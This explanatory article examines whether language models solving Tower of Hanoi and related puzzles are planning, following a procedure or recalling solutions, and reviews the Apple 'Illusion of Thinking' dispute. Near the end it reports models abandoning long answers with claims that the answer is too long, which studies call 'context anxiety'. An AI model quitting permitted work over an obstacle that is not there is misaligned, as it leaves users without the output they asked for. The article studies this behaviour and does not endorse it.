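# Planning versus procedure execution in language-model solutions to puzzles like Tower of Hanoi

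## The puzzle, the models and the question

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write out the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Researchers disagree about how the models produce those moves. A model might work out where each move leads and choose accordingly, or it might repeatedly apply a known rule or copy a solution from its training text. The disagreement matters because researchers often use such puzzles to test planning, and a high score is evidence of planning only if the model had to plan to get it.

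### The rules and the length of a solution

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas published the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. It has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, where N is the puzzle size. The disks start on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver must move the whole stack to another peg. The solver may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk of a stack, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

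Number the pegs 0, 1 and 2, and the disks from 1 (the smallest) upwards. The shortest way to bring three disks from peg 0 to peg 2 is then:

1. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2
2. Disk 2 from peg 0 to peg 1
3. Disk 1 from peg 2 to peg 1
4. Disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2
5. Disk 1 from peg 1 to peg 0
6. Disk 2 from peg 1 to peg 2
7. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2

The first three moves put the two small disks on the middle peg, the fourth moves the largest disk to the far peg, and the last three put the small disks back on top of it. The same pattern works for any number of disks, and it gives the length of the shortest solution. Suppose T(N) is the smallest number of moves that transfers N disks. A solver can move the upper N − 1 disks to the spare peg in T(N − 1) moves, move the largest disk once, then move the N − 1 disks on top of it in another T(N − 1) moves.

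No shorter route exists. The largest disk can move only when nothing lies on it and another peg is empty, so at that moment all the smaller disks must sit together on the one remaining peg. Getting them there costs at least T(N − 1) moves before the largest disk's first move, and getting them from there to the target costs at least T(N − 1) after its last. Hence

T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

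Adding 1 to both sides gives T(N) + 1 = 2(T(N − 1) + 1), so T(N) + 1 doubles with each extra disk. It equals 2 for one disk, so T(N) = 2^N − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

The solutions are long, but each position offers only two or three legal moves. The smallest disk can always go to either of the other two pegs, and at most one other move is legal. Each assignment of disks to pegs gives exactly one legal position, because the disks on a peg can lie in only one order. Ten disks therefore have 3^10, or 59,049, legal positions. The solver can undo every move, so an unhelpful legal move lengthens the solution but never makes the puzzle unsolvable.

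### Three other puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that recur in later literature. The six researchers worked at Apple, and people often call their work "the Apple paper".

Checker Jumping is played on a line of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours have to change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over exactly one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 24 for four checkers a side. Checkers cannot move backwards, so a bad move can leave the solver permanently stuck.

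In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for more. The solution for three pairs takes 11 crossings.

In Blocks World, the solver must rearrange several stacks of labelled blocks into a given configuration. The solver may move only the top block of a stack, to an empty place or onto another stack. In the Apple version, the blocks start in two stacks, with an empty third place as workspace, and must end in a single stack that alternates blocks from the two original stacks.

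Solution length doubles with each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi, grows with the square of N in Checker Jumping, and grows roughly in proportion to N in the other two puzzles. Puzzles with the same N can therefore require very different numbers of moves. Ten blocks, for example, take far fewer moves than ten disks.

### How a language model writes out a solution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. Once trained, the model writes its answer one token at a time, computing each token from the text it was given and the tokens it has already written.

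At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. The temperature is a number that sets how random the draw is. The software divides every score by it before applying softmax, so that with score z_i for token i and temperature τ, the probability of token i is

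p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

Suppose one token scores 2 points more than another. At temperature 1, the software is about 7 times as likely to pick the higher-scoring token, and at temperature 0.5, about 55 times. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of picking the top-scoring token approaches 1. In practice, identical inputs may still give different outputs even at temperature 0, as Anthropic warns its users.

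Temperature matters for puzzles because a model can assign the highest probability to the right move and still randomly sample a wrong one. Shojaee and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments. Experimenters today cannot always remove this randomness. According to the programming tutorial site Real Python, Anthropic's developer API rejects any temperature other than 1 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

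A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before its final answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, attributes the practice to a 2022 finding that models answer arithmetic and symbolic problems better when a user asks them to write out the steps. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 models to do this without being asked, using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The resulting traces contain attempts at different strategies and corrections of earlier mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says such systems have improved particularly in mathematics, coding and science.

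The improvement requires more tokens. Many current models let the user set how much reasoning they do. *Exstill* reports that raising this setting from 25 to 100 for one such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens.

The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one run. For a reasoning model, it normally has to cover the trace as well as the answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, when a run reaches the limit, it stops and the software marks the response as incomplete. This can happen before the model has written any visible answer. A scoring program that looks only for a correct list of moves would then record a failure, although the model was cut off before it gave a list.

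Writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution quickly uses up a model's token budget as disks are added. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a set of automatically generated reasoning tests, estimates that each move takes about 12 tokens to write. At that rate, the list of moves takes 3,060 tokens for eight disks and 12,276 for ten, without any reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per run. By the *BeyondBench* estimate, the 4,095 moves for twelve disks would fit into that budget, but the 8,191 moves for thirteen would not, even if the model wrote nothing else. Shojaee and colleagues also instructed the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their reasoning. With ten disks, 64,000 tokens leave room for about five complete lists, including the final answer.

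Shojaee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 because they could read what those models wrote before answering. OpenAI does not show customers its models' reasoning text, so the researchers used o3-mini only where the final answer was enough.

### One list of moves, two ways of finding it

Suppose two solvers face the three-disk puzzle. Only disk 1 can move at first, and it can go to peg 1 or peg 2. The first solver works out where each choice leads. If disk 1 goes to peg 2, disk 2 can go to peg 1 and disk 1 can join it there, which leaves peg 2 free for the largest disk. If disk 1 goes to peg 1, the same steps put the two small disks on peg 2, where the largest disk has to go. So the first solver picks peg 2, and chooses each later move in the same way.

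The second solver follows a rule without picturing anything. On odd-numbered moves, it shifts disk 1 one step along the circuit from peg 0 to peg 2 to peg 1 and back to peg 0. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. Both solvers print the seven moves listed above.

A program that checks the moves gives full marks to both solvers, and would do the same for a third who had memorised the list. A language model may not even need to have memorised the three-disk solution, because Shojaee and colleagues included it in their prompt as an example of the answer format. The first solver is planning, the second is executing a procedure and the third is recalling the answer, but we can't tell which is which from the printed moves.

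Psychologists studying people ran into the same difficulty. In 1975 Herbert Simon, a founder of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, analysed the strategies that could solve the Tower of Hanoi. He found four classes of strategy, which Goldwater (2010) summarises in *Models of Problem Solving*, a University of Edinburgh lecture. One breaks the problem into smaller problems, two respond to visible features of the current position, and one is rote learning. They differ in how much the solver has to keep in mind and in how well they carry over to more disks. An experimenter can test for these differences, for example by adding a fourth disk. Someone who has only memorised the seven moves for three disks will get stuck, while someone who knows how to break the problem down can carry on.

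The same solver can also change methods. Goldwater describes a 1979 study in which Anzai and Simon recorded what one person said aloud during four attempts at the five-disk puzzle. In the first attempt, she mostly avoided undoing her last move or moving the same disk twice in a row. By the third, she was setting goals and breaking them into smaller ones. So a language model may not solve the puzzle the same way at every size, and two models with the same score may use different methods.

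### A public dispute

The question reached a wide public in June 2025, when the Apple paper appeared. Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models solved small puzzles but almost none beyond some size, and concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Critics answered that the tests had measured something other than problem-solving ability. One reply, as Srivastava and colleagues summarise it, attributed many of the supposed reasoning failures to limits on text length, ambiguous instructions and solutions longer than the models could output. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped some of the largest puzzles and responded to their critics, arguing that the models' first errors come much too early in the list of moves for a shortage of tokens to explain them.

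## What separates planning, procedure execution and recall

A solver is planning if it chooses a move by representing the later positions that its options lead to and comparing them. It is executing a procedure if it produces moves by applying fixed rules step by step, without comparing alternatives. It is recalling if it reproduces a sequence of moves it has seen before, or a close variant of one, which for a language model means a sequence in its training text.

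For each legal move, a planner works out the resulting position and estimates how many more moves it would need to reach the goal from there. It then picks the move with the smallest estimate. A solver following a procedure computes a single next move from the current position, or from the number of moves made so far, without considering alternatives. A solver that recalls the solution only needs to know that it has reached move m, and copies the m-th entry from a stored list.

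Applying a memorised rule counts here as executing a procedure, not as recall. Barbay (2016) writes in *Bouncing Towers move faster than Hanoï Towers, but still require exponential time* that the standard solution is so short that most computer science students memorise it and repeat it in exams without truly understanding it. A student who then applies it to nine disks has memorised a few lines of instructions and must work out the 511 moves from them.

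### Solving the standard puzzle without looking ahead

The argument that gave the length of the shortest solution also gives a method for writing it out. To move k disks from one peg to another:

```
move(k, from, to):
    if k = 0, stop
    spare = 3 − from − to
    move(k − 1, from, spare)
    print "disk k: from → to"
    move(k − 1, spare, to)
```

The peg numbers 0, 1 and 2 add up to 3, so the subtraction finds the remaining peg. Running move(3, 0, 2) prints the seven moves for three disks. The procedure calls itself, so the program has to put each goal on hold while it completes a smaller one. It keeps the unfinished goals in a stack, a list from which it always takes the most recent entry first. Ten disks need 1,023 moves but never more than about ten unfinished goals at once. In this method, which psychologists call goal recursion, the solver turns each goal into smaller goals that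 must be met first. The program never compares alternative moves, and it doesn't need a record of what is on the pegs.

One rule for solving Tower of Hanoi needs no stack. It moves the smallest disk around a fixed circuit of pegs on every other move, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't use that disk. *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (Allouche and Shallit, 2009) attributes the rule to Raoul Olive, a nephew of the puzzle's inventor. It works for any number of disks if the circuit runs in the right direction. To move the tower from peg 0 to peg 2, the smallest disk follows 0 → 2 → 1 → 0 if the number of disks is odd and 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 if it is even.

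A shortest solution moves the smallest disk every other time. Moving it twice in a row wastes a move, since it could have gone straight to where it ended up, and moving a larger disk twice in a row only puts it back. The solver's only choice is therefore which way to send the smallest disk.

Whether N is odd or even determines that choice. If the three pegs are arranged in a circle, the direct step from the start to the target goes one way around, and the two steps through the spare peg go the other way. A single disk takes the direct step. To move a tower with one more disk, the solver moves the smaller tower twice, from the start to the spare peg and then from the spare peg to the target. Both transfers run in the opposite direction to the direct step. The smallest disk therefore keeps to one direction throughout a solution, and that direction flips each time the tower grows by a disk.

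The solver can also work out which disk moves at any step from the move number. When that number is written in binary, the position of its rightmost 1, counted from the right, is the number of the disk. Moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary, so they shift disks 1, 2, 1 and 3. This follows from the recursion. The largest of N disks moves once, at move 2^(N−1), with equal numbers of moves before and after it. Adding 2^(N−1) to a smaller move number leaves the rightmost 1 in place, so the rule gives the same order of disks in the second half as in the first.

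Every disk goes round a circuit, for the same reason that the smallest does, and disks next to each other in size go opposite ways. That is enough to find, say, move 612 of the ten-disk solution to peg 2 without any of the other 1,022:

- In binary, 612 is 1001100100. The lowest 1 is third from the right, so disk 3 moves.
- Disk 3 moves at the odd multiples of 4. Since 612 is 4 × 153, and 153 is the 77th odd number, this is the disk's 77th move.
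- In this solution, the largest disk goes directly from peg 0 to peg 2. Disk 3 is seven sizes smaller, so its direction has flipped seven times and its circuit is 0 → 1 → 2 → 0.
- After 76 steps round that circuit, it stands on peg 1. Move 612 takes it from peg 1 to peg 2.

A solver can do this "with eyes closed", as Allouche and Shallit put it, and with an amount of memory that does not grow with the number of disks. They also give a version that consists of nothing but text substitution. Writing 0→1 for "move the top disk of peg 0 to peg 1", the rules are:

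| Replace | with |
|---|---|
| 0→1 | 0→1, 0→2 |
| 0→2 | 1→2, 0→1 |
| 1→2 | 2→0, 2→1 |
| 1→0 | 0→1, 2→0 |
| 2→0 | 1→2, 1→0 |
| 2→1 | 2→0, 1→2 |

The procedure starts with the single move 0→1 and repeatedly replaces every move in the list with its pair, doubling the list each time. After three rounds the list is 0→1, 0→2, 1→2, 0→1, 2→0, 2→1, 0→1, 0→2, and its first seven entries move three disks from peg 0 to peg 1. More rounds give solutions for more disks. Someone could follow these rules without knowing that the symbols had anything to do with disks.

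As the list grows, its beginning stays the same, so a single infinite sequence of moves solves the puzzle for every N. Its first 2^N − 1 moves bring N disks to peg 1 if N is odd and to peg 2 if N is even. The shortest ten-disk and twelve-disk solutions to peg 2 therefore begin with the same 1,023 moves, which make up all of the ten-disk solution and about a quarter of the twelve-disk one. The eleven-disk solution to peg 2 begins with the same moves, but with pegs 1 and 2 swapped. Allouche and Shallit show that if every fourth move in the sequence is left out, the remaining moves follow a pattern that repeats every twelve places.

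A long correct opening is therefore poor evidence of planning. A model that had memorised the ten-disk solution could make the first 1,023 moves of the twelve-disk puzzle correctly and then be unable to continue. This matters for arguments based on where a model makes its first mistake.

A general route-finding program would treat the ten-disk puzzle as a map of 59,049 positions and search it for a path. *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, a theoretical and experimental paper on language models, compares such general methods with the simple algorithms that the puzzle's symmetry allows. It shows theoretically that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can express certain simple algorithms more easily than general search. This makes procedure execution a serious candidate whenever a model solves the standard puzzle, since planning would be a harder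 way to get the same answer, but it doesn't establish which method a trained model uses.

### An irregular start

An irregular start is a legal starting position in which the disks are not all stacked on one peg. For example, disk 3 might be on peg 0, disk 2 on peg 2 and disk 1 on peg 1, and the solver has to move all three to peg 2.

Goal recursion works here with one addition: if a disk is already where the current goal needs it, leave it there and turn to the next smaller one. Disk 3 has to get to peg 2, so disks 1 and 2 must first go to peg 1. Disk 2 is on peg 2, and it can't go to peg 1 until disk 1 has moved out of the way to peg 0. That settles the first move, and the rest follow in the same way:

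1. Disk 1 from peg 1 to peg 0
2. Disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1
3. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 1
4. Disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2
5. Disk 1 from peg 1 to peg 0
6. Disk 2 from peg 1 to peg 2
7. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2

The solution takes seven moves, as many as the standard three-disk puzzle, and the disks move in the same order. Only the pegs differ, but that difference makes the fixed circuit fail. For three disks and target peg 2, the circuit is 0 → 2 → 1 → 0. It correctly sends disk 1 from peg 1 to peg 0 on the first move. On the third move, it sends disk 1 to peg 2, but the disk should return to peg 1.

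A solver that sticks to the circuit gets no sign of an error, because all its moves remain legal. After the wrong turn, disk 2 goes from peg 1 to peg 0, disk 1 from peg 2 to peg 1, and disk 2 from peg 0 to peg 2, which restores the starting position. The solver will repeat these six moves forever without ever moving disk 3. Running the circuit the other way collects all three disks in five moves, but on peg 1.

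Goal recursion and the fixed circuit give identical answers on the standard puzzle but different answers on irregular starts. Both are procedures, so a model that fails on irregular starts may have learned only the narrower one, the fixed circuit.

Goal recursion also finds the shortest solution from any legal start, provided that the goal is a complete tower on one peg. If disk k is the largest disk out of place, moving it directly to the target requires at most 2^(k−1) − 1 moves to collect the smaller disks on the spare peg, one move for disk k, and 2^(k−1) − 1 moves to put the smaller disks on top of it, for a total of at most 2^k − 1. The alternative is to move disk k to the spare peg first and to the target later. Between those two moves, all the smaller disks must move from the target to the peg that disk k came from, and afterwards they must move back. Those two transfers and the two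 moves of disk k alone take 2^k moves. The direct route is therefore always shorter, and the solver never has to compare the two.

### Where planning and procedure overlap

Goal recursion resembles planning in that the solver represents a future state. In the example above, it makes its first move to reach a position three moves later, with disks 1 and 2 together on peg 1. The solver does not compare that position with any other, because the rule specifies which one to aim for. By the definitions used here, a solver that follows a known recursive rule is executing a procedure, though a broader definition of "planning" that covered any reasoning about future goals would include it.

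Planning can be a procedure too. A chess program that examines every line of play to a fixed depth follows an algorithm as mechanical as the recursion above, but it is still planning because it compares the outcomes of different moves. The useful difference between planning and other procedure execution is whether the method weighs alternatives when it chooses.

The Tower of Hanoi does sometimes call for that, when the goal is something other than a complete tower. Suppose disk 3 starts on peg 0 and disks 1 and 2 start on peg 2, and the solver has to swap them. Plain goal recursion moves disk 3 directly to its goal, which takes seven moves in total: three to clear disks 1 and 2 to peg 1, one to move disk 3 to peg 2, and three to bring the small disks to peg 0. But peg 1 is empty, so the solver can move disk 3 there first, bring the small disks to peg 0 in three moves, and then move disk 3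 to peg 2, for a total of five moves.

From other positions the direct route is shorter, so a solver that must find the shortest solution between two arbitrary positions may have to work out both routes and compare them. This is ordinary route-finding, and *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, a computational study of how people solve the puzzle, represents the three-disk version as a map of 27 positions, where any position can be the start and any other the goal. A solver that needs only a legal solution can ignore the shorter route and use goal recursion throughout.

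### What each method predicts

Adding disks is one of several changes that can help tell the three methods apart. The table gives the expected results of four. A disguised puzzle keeps the structure but changes the wording, for instance by replacing disks and pegs with other objects. In the interrupted version, the experimenter asks the solver to continue from a half-finished position.

| Change | Planning | Procedure execution | Recall |
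|---|---|---|---|
| More disks | Succeeds until there are too many later positions to consider | Succeeds until the solver slips or runs out of room | Fails once the solution is longer than any stored list, perhaps after a correct opening |
| Disguised puzzle | Succeeds once the solver has understood the rules | Succeeds if the solver sees that its procedure applies | Fails if the solver does not connect the new wording with the stored list |
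| Irregular start | Succeeds | Goal recursion succeeds, the fixed circuit can fail | Fails unless the solver has seen that start or can find the position in a stored solution |
| Interrupted solution | Succeeds from the position alone | Goal recursion succeeds, the fixed circuit needs to know which disk moved last | Fails unless the solver can find its place in the list |

All three columns predict failure at some size, so a falling score on larger puzzles does little by itself to distinguish them. A planner that searches widely faces the steepest growth in work, because each extra disk triples the number of legal positions. For a procedure, an extra disk leaves the effort per move about the same but doubles the number of moves. If the procedure works from the current position, it also depends on state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of where every piece is after each move.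 One error in that record can ruin all the later moves, even if the solver follows a correct rule.

A solver that relies on recall has trouble resuming an interrupted puzzle, because its stored list contains moves and not the positions of the disks. If it receives only a position, it would have to replay the list from the beginning until that position came up. If someone made a wrong move before handing the puzzle over, the position may never come up.

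Disguise is the hardest of the four changes to interpret, because it can make the puzzle harder for people too. Blessing, in a study of transfer of learning, notes that earlier researchers had found large differences in difficulty between versions of the Tower of Hanoi with the same formal structure. One explanation was that people find some versions easier to relate to their knowledge of the real world. A language model that does worse on a disguised puzzle may have been reciting a memorized solution to the original, or the new wording may be harder for it to follow, as it can be for people.

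Changing the rules gives a stricter test. Barbay describes two variants that university teachers could use to catch students who have only memorised the standard answer. In one, disks enter and leave each tower at the bottom instead of the top, and the solution is the same. In the other, they enter and leave in the middle, so three disks need only five moves, and ten disks need 243 instead of 1,023. Neither the standard list of moves nor the standard recursion is any use for this second variant, so a solver would have to work out a new method.

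The four changes can expose a solver that is only reciting, but success on all of them would not show that the solver was comparing alternatives, because goal recursion also succeeds in every row of the table. Testing for comparison would require problems like the three-disk swap, where the obvious recursion gives a longer solution than necessary, and scoring the solver on the length of its solution.

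### The same question about people

Herbert Simon's "The Functional Equivalence of Problem Solving Skills" (1975) analyzes strategies for the Tower of Hanoi. The strategies differ in memory load and in how well they carry over to more disks. In a later passage that McAllister quotes in *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming* (1985), Simon observed that they also differ in the concepts they require and in what the solver has to check by looking.

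The last difference is between goal recursion and what Simon called perceptual strategies. Welsh and Huizinga (2005) explain in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* that someone using goal recursion only needs to know which goal in the stack comes next and doesn't need to keep looking at the disks. Someone using a perceptual strategy chooses moves based on what is on the pegs. In the simple version, which Fum and Del Missier describe in *Adaptive Selection of Problem Solving Strategies*, the solver finds the next disk that belongs on the target peg, clears any smaller disks off it and then off the target, moves the disk, and starts again. Followed literally, this procedure can loop forever, because clearing the disk may block the target and clearing the target may cover the disk again. Fum and Del Missier had to add a stack of subgoals to their computer version to escape these loops. In Simon's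 more sophisticated version, the solver understands that the largest disk must go first but often makes an educated guess about where to put the smaller ones.

People don't seem to start with a complete plan. Welsh and Huizinga cite a 1985 study by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon in which participants solving a disguised version of the puzzle explored for a long time and then went quickly to the goal. What the participants said aloud suggested that they had no full solution in mind before their first move. Practice can also turn several decisions into one. Goldwater reports that Anzai and Simon's participant, who moved from simple constraints to subgoals over four attempts, eventually treated the transfer of the top three disks as a single move. She may have had to work out that transfer at first, but later she could just carry it out.

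People who know the procedure tend to score better. Welsh and Huizinga gave students 60 four-disk problems, each to be solved in a stated number of moves between 6 and 15, and gave credit only for a correct solution in that number of moves on the first attempt. They then asked each student how to solve a 15-move problem and checked the answer for four parts of goal recursion: moving the largest disk to its goal first, getting the smaller disks out of the way, building a small tower on the open peg, and repeating the process. Among the 81 students they analysed, those who showed more of this knowledge tended to score higher, and the order of the problems made no difference to scores. The researchers had suggested that someone who knows the recursive rule should need less planning and less working memory. The result fits that suggestion but doesn't prove it, because they asked about strategy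 only at the end, and some students may have learned the rule by solving the problems.

Moves alone often don't show which strategy a person used. Fum and Del Missier asked one group of students to solve eight four-disk problems in as few moves as possible and another group to solve them as quickly as possible. The first group waited 14.8 seconds on average before the first move and made 6.7 unnecessary moves, while the second waited 3.6 seconds and made 11. The longer pause suggests that the first group thought more about what was coming, but it doesn't show what they thought.

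The researchers then ran computer versions of several strategies and compared the number of unnecessary moves each made with the number the students made. Simon's perceptual strategy matched the careful group on all eight problems. But a different strategy, which looks ahead only a little and treats the moves of the two smallest disks as routine, matched the same group on five of the eight, so the data were compatible with both strategies.

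Clinicians nonetheless use the puzzle to measure planning. *"Cool" and "Hot" Executive Functions*, a study of patients with schizophrenia, describes tower tasks as a way to evaluate how people prepare and represent ordered sequences of actions. In each of ten increasingly difficult problems, participants had to copy a displayed arrangement of disks in a set number of steps.

In 1995 the psychologists Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman studied patients with frontal lobe damage, who do badly on the Tower of Hanoi. They compared the patients' moves with Simon's strategies and traced the difficulty to limited short-term memory and to trouble when a subgoal conflicts with the main goal. Many researchers had interpreted the low scores more broadly, as a sign of poor planning.

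The irregular start above contains a conflict of this kind. Disk 2 is already on peg 2, where it has to finish, but the solver must move it off to make room for disk 3. A person who is reluctant to undo that apparent progress will get stuck whether or not they can think several moves ahead. Memory can also cause failures. Welsh and Huizinga report that Goel and colleagues later built a computer model that used the perceptual strategy, and found that problems with more moves placed heavy demands on its working memory. Someone who can plan may therefore still score low on a long puzzle because they lose track of the disks or the goals.

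## Accuracy collapse as puzzles grow

The best-known argument that reasoning models lack general problem-solving ability rests on puzzle size:

1. A solver with a general method for a puzzle can solve it at any size its resources allow.
2. Reasoning models fail at sizes well within their resources.
3. So reasoning models have no general method for the puzzle.

Goal recursion is a procedure that also works for any number of disks, so the general method doesn't have to be planning. If the argument is sound, it is evidence against procedure execution as much as against planning. The remaining explanations would be recall or a method that works only on small towers.

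Knowing a general method guarantees a correct solution to a larger puzzle only if the solver makes no mistakes. A person who knows long multiplication would probably still slip somewhere when multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand, even with plenty of paper. A model that has to write hundreds of correct moves in a row may fail for the same reason, because a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution.

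Most critics dispute the claim that models fail even when they have enough tokens to answer. They argue that some answers were too long for the token budget, that models stopped writing while they still had tokens left, and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

### What the Apple researchers found

Shojaee and colleagues compared two pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason before answering: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share the same underlying network. They also tested o3-mini at two reasoning settings and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They analysed 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and filtered out answers that ignored the requested format. A simulator then played out the moves. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it fail.

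"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles because scores on mathematics tests were hard to interpret. Models with and without reasoning did about equally well on the MATH-500 test when given the same number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. The newer problems might need more reasoning, or fewer of them might have been in the training data. People had scored higher on the 2025 problems, which made the second explanation more plausible.

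Experimenters can make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, but models may still have learned the solution from training data. Shojaee and colleagues write in their reply to critics that solutions to these puzzles are well established and that models have probably seen programs for them in training. A high score on a small tower could therefore come from recall.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero or close to it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts was correct. So the reasoning models' advantage on medium-sized puzzles did not come only from using more tokens, and even with several attempts,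 neither kind scored much above zero on large ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven and eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk runs and collapsed at nine disks. Exactly 25 runs cannot produce 18.2%, so the number of scored runs must have varied. Apple's paper shows most accuracies only as curves, so Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had to estimate the values from the plots to compare their results with Apple's.

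The number of moves alone does not determine where accuracy collapses. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them. They conclude that puzzle size is useful for tracking a model's performance on one type of puzzle, but not for comparing different types. Another possible reason for the difference is that a solver that knows the rule for the standard Tower of Hanoi has almost nothing left to decide.

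Shojaee and colleagues also measured the length of the models' reasoning traces. The traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then began to shrink near the size where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers call this a limit on how far reasoning models can scale their effort.

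If the models had been running out of tokens, their traces should have grown until they hit the limit. Instead the traces shrank, which is evidence against the simplest version of the token-limit objection but doesn't show why the models wrote less. A model might produce a short trace for nine disks because it had no method, or because it had one but stopped before writing out the 511 moves required.

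### Whether the answers could fit

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely discussed reply to the Apple paper, attributed the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to the token limit rather than poor reasoning. Lawsen says that Anthropic's Claude Opus model did most of the writing, while he supplied the main idea and ran the experiments.

Its first version took the Apple prompt to mean that a model had to repeat the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning. At 10 tokens per move, the list takes 10 tokens after the first move, 20 after the second, and so on. For a solution of M moves the total is

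10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1).

The table compares this reading with the cost of writing the list once.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens | Tokens if the list is repeated after every move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 101 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 | 5,237,760 |
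| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 | 83,865,600 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 | 335,503,360 |

If models repeated the list after every move, they would run out of tokens at seven disks. This is close to where Apple's accuracy curves fall, which made the objection look strong. Readers then pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large puzzles. Lawsen accepted the correction and moved the original calculation to an appendix.

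If the model lists the moves only once, the token limit matters only for the largest towers. It cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes up about 4% of the budget. Even at 25 tokens per move, the eight-disk list would need 6,375 tokens, a tenth of the budget.

Apple's instruction to write out every explored solution in full could still have hurt accuracy at ten disks and above, where only a few complete solutions fit in the token budget. At eight disks, a model would have had to try about 25 complete solutions to use up its budget of about 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues report that most traces were much shorter than that.

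In the revised comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse "occurs well before these theoretical limits". He now argues that the models decide to stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He quotes a model output posted by a Twitter user, which breaks off with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He also reports that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for fifteen disks.

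This objection is that the model did not try to write the answer, while the original one was that the answer couldn't fit. One quoted output shows that this happens, but not how often, or whether it happens at eight disks as well as at fifteen. The early errors that Shojaee and colleagues cite in their reply suggest many models were writing moves and getting them wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues also dropped towers of more than twelve disks from their revised paper to address the concern about output length. This removes the sizes at which failure was unavoidable but doesn't affect the claim about seven and eight disks.

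Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World prompt. In the version he quotes, the model must give the "minimum" sequence of moves, although Apple's checker accepted any correct sequence. A computer can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest is hard in general, so a model that took the instruction literally would have been attempting a harder task than the checker required. The wording in the prompt printed in Apple's revised paper is just "the sequence of moves".

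### Models that stop early

A later study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), measured how often models' outputs included complaints about the length of the answer. It calls this behaviour "context anxiety", a name that engineers at the company Cognition had used for changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its token limit. The term describes what a model writes and does, such as writing that a task is too long for its budget and then abandoning it.

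The researchers gave six models 30 Tower of Hanoi problems at each of nine sizes between two and twelve disks. They varied the peg names and asked for one line of text per move. Their prompt asked the models to show their reasoning but, unlike Apple's, did not require a complete list of moves for every solution considered. Other language models then read the reasoning traces and flagged statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The table gives accuracy at the larger sizes and the share of each model's failures that the researchers attributed to context anxiety.

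| Model | 6 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks | Failures attributed to context anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 92% | 74% | 41% | 8% | 0% | 73.4% |
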